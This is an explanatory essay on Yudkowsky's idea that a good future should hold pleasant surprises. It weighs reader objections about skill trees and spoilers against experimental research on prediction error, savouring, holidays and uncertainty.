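One reader thought the essay described a quirk of Yudkowsky's, and that a good future should suit people who like spoilers as well as people who hate them. A world where people can find out what is coming gets closer to this than one that keeps it secret, because people who want surprises can try not to look, while secrecy leaves people who want information with no way to get it. Openness isn't perfectly fair to people who want surprises, since others may tell them what is coming, and Yudkowsky thought that merely having an easy way out could spoil a challenge. But it gives people more choice about how much to know of their own future.

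### What a skill tree is for

A comment posted many years after the essay explains much of the disagreement. Its writer argued that a skill tree can serve several purposes at once. It can make players feel they are growing more powerful, give them the puzzle of finding the best combination of abilities, and let them express themselves by shaping a character to their taste.

The puzzle and the self-expression both require information. Nobody can solve a puzzle without seeing the pieces, and a choice between unknown options expresses nothing about the person choosing. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was completely right about cases where the designer cares only about growing power.

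Games built mainly around growing power do tend to hide what is coming. In the *Zelda* and *Metroid* series, players explore a world, open a treasure chest and find a new ability. They may have had hints, such as an obstacle they couldn't yet pass or a legend about a hero who could do something remarkable. They don't choose the ability, so they can't choose it badly. The *World of Warcraft* player with the pony said they had the most fun in games like *Metroid*.

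The commenter liked puzzles, but had found that planning for new abilities far in advance made them less exciting to gain, and believed many games would improve if they hid more. This is useful support for Yudkowsky from someone who also accepts the designers' main point.

The distinction also applies to lives. Yudkowsky's two worlds concern abilities that come to everyone with age, which are like the contents of the treasure chest. A career or a marriage is more like a branch of a skill tree, because choosing it rules out others and reflects who you are. His argument is strongest for improvements that people neither choose nor need to prepare for.

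### Telling people part of it

Several readers proposed showing people a little of what lies ahead. One wanted to know what the next level would bring, and perhaps the one after that, but wanted the third to remain a mystery. People would then always have something definite to look forward to and something left to discover.

How far ahead people need to see depends on how early they have to decide. Suppose a player must put points into agility by level 6 in order to fly at level 10. A player who can see only two levels ahead won't learn about flying until level 8, which is too late. At level 6, they would need to see four levels ahead. In life, someone choosing how to spend the next twenty years would need at least a rough idea of what those years will be like.

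Another compromise is to tell people what kinds of good things exist but leave out the particulars. The reader who had complained about a lack of agency wanted to know that people marry and that children make many of them happy, but did not want to see a film of their own future marriage, because watching it would use up some of the happiness in advance. Another reader made a similar distinction about *Final Fantasy*. Reading the maps and the strategy guide had ruined the game for them, but reading the list of spells had done no harm, because the spells were tools and the puzzle was how to use them.

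Randomness can produce the same result without anyone keeping a secret. In *Diablo II* the skills are public, so players can plan their characters, but the magical equipment they find is mostly random. In *Sword of the Stars*, a strategy game about space empires, each technology has only a certain chance of leading to the next, and the chance differs between species, so players know which technologies they might get but not which ones they will.

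Telling people what kinds of good things are coming, but not the particulars, seems the better of the two main compromises because it works over any length of time. People can still be surprised by which good thing happens, and a reasonable person can expect that kind of surprise. However, this compromise rules out the secretive world, where older people refuse to discuss whole aspects of growing up.

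### Later uses of the essay

When LessWrong readers reread Yudkowsky's old posts in early 2013, one of them called this essay "questionable in hindsight" in a comment under *[SEQ RERUN] Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises*. The commenter asked about research on the pleasure of planning holidays and mentioned how much people love even the illusion of control.

Academic work on Fun Theory has concentrated on whether fun could run out. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) borrowed Yudkowsky's idea of a "fun space" containing every activity that isn't boring, but not his rule about surprises. They defined a function, fun(x, y), which is true when a mind x has fun with a piece of information y. The mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge, and it must either never have done so before (novelty fun) or enjoy the work of doing it (process fun). Euler could enjoy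 finding a new proof that there are infinitely many primes even though he already knew the result, which Euclid had proved some 2,000 years earlier.

Their distinction helps to show what people would lose by knowing in advance. Reading about an ability removes some of the novelty but leaves the process of learning to use it. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had enjoyed proving mathematical theorems that they could have looked up, and another pointed out that the description of a skill is hardly the reward for learning it.

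*Varieties of Doom* (2025), which links to *31 Laws of Fun*, discusses the misery of living among far superior minds. It describes a novella, *Friendship Is Optimal*, in which a superintelligence creates new people to be each person's ideal friends. This discussion is closer to Yudkowsky's concern that people would be overshadowed than to his concern that they would know too much.

A catalogue of ways the future could be better than the present, published in January 2020, adopted the rule under the title of his essay. Its version is weaker than the original, since improvements need only "sometimes" come as pleasant surprises. In the next entry, people might live through distinct phases, some of which would make no sense to anyone in an earlier one, much as children can't understand what it is like to be an adult. Older people could answer every question honestly, but younger people would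 still have to reach the later phases to understand them.

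## What studies of surprise, anticipation and spoilers show

Yudkowsky couldn't think of a good experiment showing that an unannounced gift pleases people more than an announced one. Researchers have tested parts of that claim, some before he wrote. None of the experiments below directly compares his two worlds.

### Better than expected

Much of the evidence on surprise comes from gambling games. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices in a brain scanner. Each choice was between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, which took six seconds to resolve. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. This equation fitted their ratings best:

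Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial, t. CR is the sure amount if the person took it. EV is the gamble's expected value if the person chose it instead, and RPE is the prediction error, the gamble's payout minus its expected value. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much CR, EV and RPE matter, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08).

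Participants finished with £28.51 on average but were no happier than when they started, which fits the hedonic treadmill. The weights on sure amounts, expected value and prediction error were all positive, and the weight on prediction error was larger than the weight on expected value. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives the weights from this line of research as 0.52, 0.35 and 0.8 respectively. With those figures, winning £2 in a gamble with even odds of £2 or nothing adds 0.35 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.15 units of happiness. If the alternative was £1, the person expected £1.50, and the same £2 adds only 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.93.

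So people enjoy a given prize more if they expected less, as Yudkowsky thought. But they don't gain from uncertainty as such. The gamble between £2 and nothing adds 1.15 when it pays and takes away 0.45 when it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.35, while a sure £1 adds 0.52. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that the prize always comes in his good future.

In a further experiment with 21 people, Rutledge and colleagues hid the outcomes of about half the gambles. Participants were happier after choosing a promising gamble even if they never learned how it turned out. The researchers concluded that lowering people's expectations makes them less happy until the outcome arrives, which limits the benefit of lowering them. They also used their equation to work out that an airline with a one-hour delay to announce would make the average passenger happier overall by first announcing a 50% chance of a six-hour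 delay.

The pattern has held up fairly well. Rutledge and colleagues found it again among 18,420 people who played a short version of the game on their phones, and *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a replication with methods registered in advance, mostly confirmed the original results. But the phone data are weaker evidence than such a large sample would usually provide, because expected winnings in that game were close to zero, so the prize and the surprise were nearly the same number. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed the data, a model in which happiness depended only on winnings fitted almost as well, with an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.60. The laboratory version with hidden outcomes separates the prize from the surprise better, and in it happiness rose with the amount won and fell with the amount people had expected.

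What people are surprised about also seems to matter. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. Before each bet, participants saw how many points they could win on each car. The points were unrelated to the car's chance of winning, which participants had to learn from the results. Their happiness depended much more on how surprising their car's win was than on how many points it won them. This is encouraging given Yudkowsky's worry that each improvement must be larger than the last, although winning would have to keep being surprising.

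Participants in the same experiment were happier when one car stayed the better bet throughout (55 out of 100 on average) than when the better car changed every 20 races (49.5). Some of that gap may be because they bet less well when the odds kept changing. The result is still weak evidence against making life unpredictable for the sake of surprise.

In all these games, people knew what they might win. Nobody received something they had never thought of, which is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind.

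### A gift worth 100

Daswani and Leike took the idea further and defined happiness as prediction error. Their subject was reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards, and they set aside whether such programs feel anything. An agent's happiness at a given step is

r + γV(new) − V(old)

where r is the reward it has just received, V(old) is the total future reward it expected before this step, and V(new) is what it expects now. Here γ is a discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the further off it is. The formula covers news as well as gifts. In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her prospects have got much worse, so overall she is unhappy.

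Suppose γ is 0.9 and you learn that a gift worth 100 will arrive in ten steps. The news makes you happier by 0.9¹⁰ × 100, or about 35. Waiting adds nothing to your happiness, because you expected the gift to get nearer. Its arrival adds nothing either, because by then you were expecting the full 100. If nobody tells you about the gift, your happiness doesn't change until it arrives, when you get the full 100.

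The surprise scores 100 against 35, but it comes ten steps later, so it is worth about 35 today if you discount later happiness at the same rate as later rewards. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the general rule. The discounted sum of all the prediction errors equals the true value of what was coming minus the value you put on it at the start, because the estimates in between cancel out. You expected nothing at the start in either case, so the announcement makes no difference to the total.

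The tie also holds if you don't discount at all, since the news is then worth 100 as soon as you hear it. The surprise comes out ahead only if you discount later rewards but whoever is adding up your happiness does not. That may be a reasonable way to judge a life, but no experiment can show that it is.

The definition is also a problem for a life full of surprises. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, which is a formal version of the puzzle about expecting surprises. Only luck can make such an agent happy, and luck averages out, because the slight disappointments on days without a gift cancel the pleasure on days with one.

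An agent that doesn't yet know its world can also be happy because it expects too little, but this pessimism can make it miss larger rewards. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and receive nothing, or lose 1 to move somewhere that gives it 2 at every step from then on. An agent that expects little from moving never tries it, so it avoids disappointment but never finds the better place. People who know nothing of what lies ahead could make the same mistake, unless they have enough vague hope to go and look.

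Taken literally, the theorem means that people who understood their world perfectly would be neither happy nor unhappy on average, however good their lives were. This is a reason to doubt the definition as an account of human happiness, and Daswani and Leike acknowledge that it doesn't explain why people differ in their usual level of happiness. The definition is more useful as a check on the argument from pleasure. If only surprise counts, keeping quiet about what is coming mostly moves happiness from one date to another.

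News that something good is coming can itself be a pleasant surprise, although Yudkowsky contrasted being told with being surprised. An experiment with pigeons, which Gershman describes, shows this. In 1974 Kendall let pigeons choose between a guaranteed reward, which a white light always preceded, and a 50% chance of one. If they took the chance, a green light signalled that the reward was coming and a red light that it wasn't. The pigeons preferred the chance, although it gave them half as much food on average. When the coloured lights no longer predicted anything, the pigeons strongly preferred the guaranteed reward. The white light was no news, because food always followed it, whereas the green light was a pleasant surprise that came before the food.

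### The pleasure of waiting

Many people, including the readers who enjoyed looking forward to a skill one level away, would disagree with the prediction-error account that waiting for a known gift is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now for various outcomes, either immediately or after delays of between three hours and ten years. On average, they would pay more for a kiss from the film star of their choice if it came in three days than if it came immediately, in three hours or in a day. They valued a gain of four dollars less the longer they had to wait, which is the usual pattern.

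Loewenstein called the pleasure of looking forward "savouring" and built a model of it. A person gains by postponing a pleasure that lasts for a time L when

(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

Here α measures how vividly the person can imagine the pleasure, δ measures how quickly savouring weakens as the event gets further away, and r is the ordinary discount rate. The left side is what the person gains in savouring from a short delay, and the right side is what they lose by waiting. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.01 per day, the two sides are about 0.048 and 0.010 for a pleasure lasting one day, so it is better to delay it. For one lasting 100 days, they are 0.50 and 0.63, so it is better to have it now.

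In Yudkowsky's two worlds, the abilities arrive at the same age, and the only difference is whether people know about them in advance. In Loewenstein's model, knowing about a good thing can only help, because savouring is always pleasant and surprise adds nothing. With the same figures and a long wait, savouring adds about 53% to the value of a one-day pleasure but less than 6% to the value of a permanent one. So if the model is roughly right, telling people about a kiss matters much more than telling them about an ability they will keep for centuries.

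The survey is weak evidence because it was small, the payments were hypothetical, and a stated price doesn't measure how anyone felt during the three days. The model also leaves out the frustration that made one *World of Warcraft* player miserable over a pony. Hardisty and Weber (2020) include it in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, where they treat the wait for something good as a mixture of savouring and impatience. As recently as 2025, Vichiengior, Ackermann and Palmer wrote in *When waiting makes sense* that little was known about what goes on in people's minds while they wait.

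A reader who criticized Yudkowsky's essay in 2013 had in mind research on holidays and happiness. Nawijn, Marchand and colleagues (2010), in *Vacationers happier, but most not happier after a holiday*, used questionnaires that 1,530 Dutch adults answered during 2006. Of these, 974 took a holiday that summer. The researchers scored happiness as how often people had enjoyed their daily tasks, minus how often they had felt unhappy or dejected. Before the trip, holidaymakers scored 2.25 and the others 2.07. Afterwards the two groups didn't differ. Only people who had found their holiday "very relaxed" got a boost in happiness after the trip, and it was gone within eight weeks.

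Nawijn and colleagues offered anticipation only as a possible explanation for the earlier difference. If they were right, looking forward to a holiday did more for most people than having been on one. But they didn't decide who went away, and happier people, or people with easier lives, may take more holidays. Two of the three pre-trip questionnaires came at least eight weeks before the trip, when some people may not have booked yet. The difference was small, about a sixth of the usual variation among holidaymakers.

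The fading of a holiday's benefits is better established. Kroesen and Handy (2014) cite a meta-analysis and several later studies in which the benefits were small and soon disappeared. This strengthens the case for anticipation, since people can look forward to a trip for months, longer than the afterglow lasts. But the evidence doesn't show that a surprise holiday would be worse, because everyone in the Dutch survey presumably knew they were going.

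### Not knowing which, and not knowing why

The title of Yudkowsky's essay makes best sense if people know that something good is coming but not what it is. In *Quantity versus uncertainty* (2007), researchers tested something very close to this. They told some participants that they had won one prize, others that they had won two, and a third group that they had won one of two prizes, without saying which. The third group stayed in a good mood longest, longer even than the people who had won both prizes.

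This is the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's position, and it doesn't depend on anyone getting more than they expected. Participants got pleasure from not knowing which of two good prizes they would receive. But they could picture both prizes, which people with only a vague hope can't do, so the experiment supports telling people what kinds of good things are coming and leaving out the particulars.

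Wilson and colleagues (2005), in *The pleasures of uncertainty*, had already shown that people stay happy longer about something they can't explain. In one of three experiments, people unexpectedly received a dollar coin attached to a card whose text was either easy or hard to make sense of. Those with the puzzling card stayed in a good mood longer. Wilson and colleagues explained this as a paradox of pleasure, in which people try to make sense of good events and enjoy them less once they succeed. Dean (2008), in *How to Feel More Pleasure*, concluded that you should smile mysteriously when people ask why you have given them a present. He added that making sense of upsetting events helps people recover from them, so being mysterious about misfortunes would be a bad idea.

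The coin experiment concerns good things that have already happened. It is less relevant to the secretive world than to the weirdtopia, where people keep science secret. It also counts against Yudkowsky's account of scientific joy, in which the pleasure comes when the answer makes everything fit. The experiment's result and his account may both be true, since people can enjoy a mystery while it lasts and enjoy solving it, and still feel flat a week later.

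Wilson and colleagues also asked other people to predict how they would feel. These forecasters overwhelmingly preferred to be in the group that understood what had happened, and tended to think they would be in a better mood there. If people misjudge how a puzzling card will affect their mood for a few minutes, readers' votes for the open world are poor evidence of how they would feel in either world. Yudkowsky's own feeling that the secretive world was more alive is poor evidence for the same reason. The votes do still show what people want, and someone can want to be in control of their life without predicting that it will improve their mood.

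Uncertainty may also help people enjoy what they already have. Gregory and colleagues (2021) showed 397 people a film that made them feel uncertain, a film that suggested order, or a neutral film. Those who saw the film about uncertainty reported stronger intentions to savour good experiences. The researchers then gave fliers to 201 passers-by on a busy city street, and people whose flier suggested uncertainty were more likely to stop and smell a bouquet of roses. These results are consistent with Yudkowsky's complaint that seeing a splendid future distracted him from the present. But uncertainty may make people savour good things because they fear losing them. Yudkowsky's citizens have good reason to expect that life will keep improving, so the effect may not apply to them.

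These findings are hard to apply to a whole life because the studies covered such short periods. The holiday survey followed people for 32 weeks, and the prize experiment dealt with a passing mood. In Yudkowsky's secretive world, someone might spend a century not knowing what their elders know. A question that is delightful for an afternoon could become maddening over a century, or people could stop thinking about it and get no pleasure from it. Participants in an experiment also have little reason to resent the person who knows which prize they have won.

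### Knowing the ending

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether spoilers ruin a story. *The Cost of Clairvoyance*, a study of film audiences, bears on the question but doesn't settle it. Three weeks before the release of *Star Wars: The Last Jedi*, participants watched the trailer and predicted how happy and nostalgic the film would make them. Three weeks after the release, they reported whether they had seen it and how they had felt. People who had felt happier and more nostalgic than they predicted enjoyed the film more.

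This looks like the gambling result on a larger scale, with a film in place of a £2 prize. However, people who feel happy during a film will tend to say they enjoyed it, whatever they predicted, and these people are the most likely to have felt better than they predicted. The predictions were also about feelings, and a viewer can know exactly how a film ends and still be wrong about how it will make them feel. Testing the effect of spoilers requires choosing at random who is told the ending.

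Some research also supports readers who like to know what happens. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, studies of perception suggest that people feel good when they predict correctly. A surprise in a gambling game can mean that you won more than you expected, but in a perception task it means only that you were wrong. Someone who reads the plot first gives up the surprise but gets to watch their predictions come true, and some people may prefer that.

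### News in instalments

Yudkowsky's complaint that the status screen gave all the good news at once depends on an assumption about people, as the square-root example did. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment by Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter on how people like to receive news. Participants could uncover three cards, which determined their prize, either one at a time or several together. They preferred to find out gradually when the cards stood for sums of money, but a substantial fraction of the same people wanted to know everything at once when the cards stood for chances of winning.

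The researchers suggest that with sums of money, people hope the next card will improve the total, while a probability may be harder to picture. A list of future abilities seems more like the money because each item is a definite thing to look forward to, so the experiment gives Yudkowsky some support. But it measured what people chose, not how much they enjoyed it, and Wilson's forecasters show that the two can differ. The cards could also disappoint, whereas every ability on the status screen was good news.

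People like improvement itself. Gershman cites studies in which people preferred payments that rose over time, even when they added up to less, and others in which people reported more satisfaction and better moods when things were getting better. This supports Yudkowsky's eighth law, that lives should keep improving. But the payment studies don't show that the improvements should be surprises, because people could see every payment in advance when they chose.
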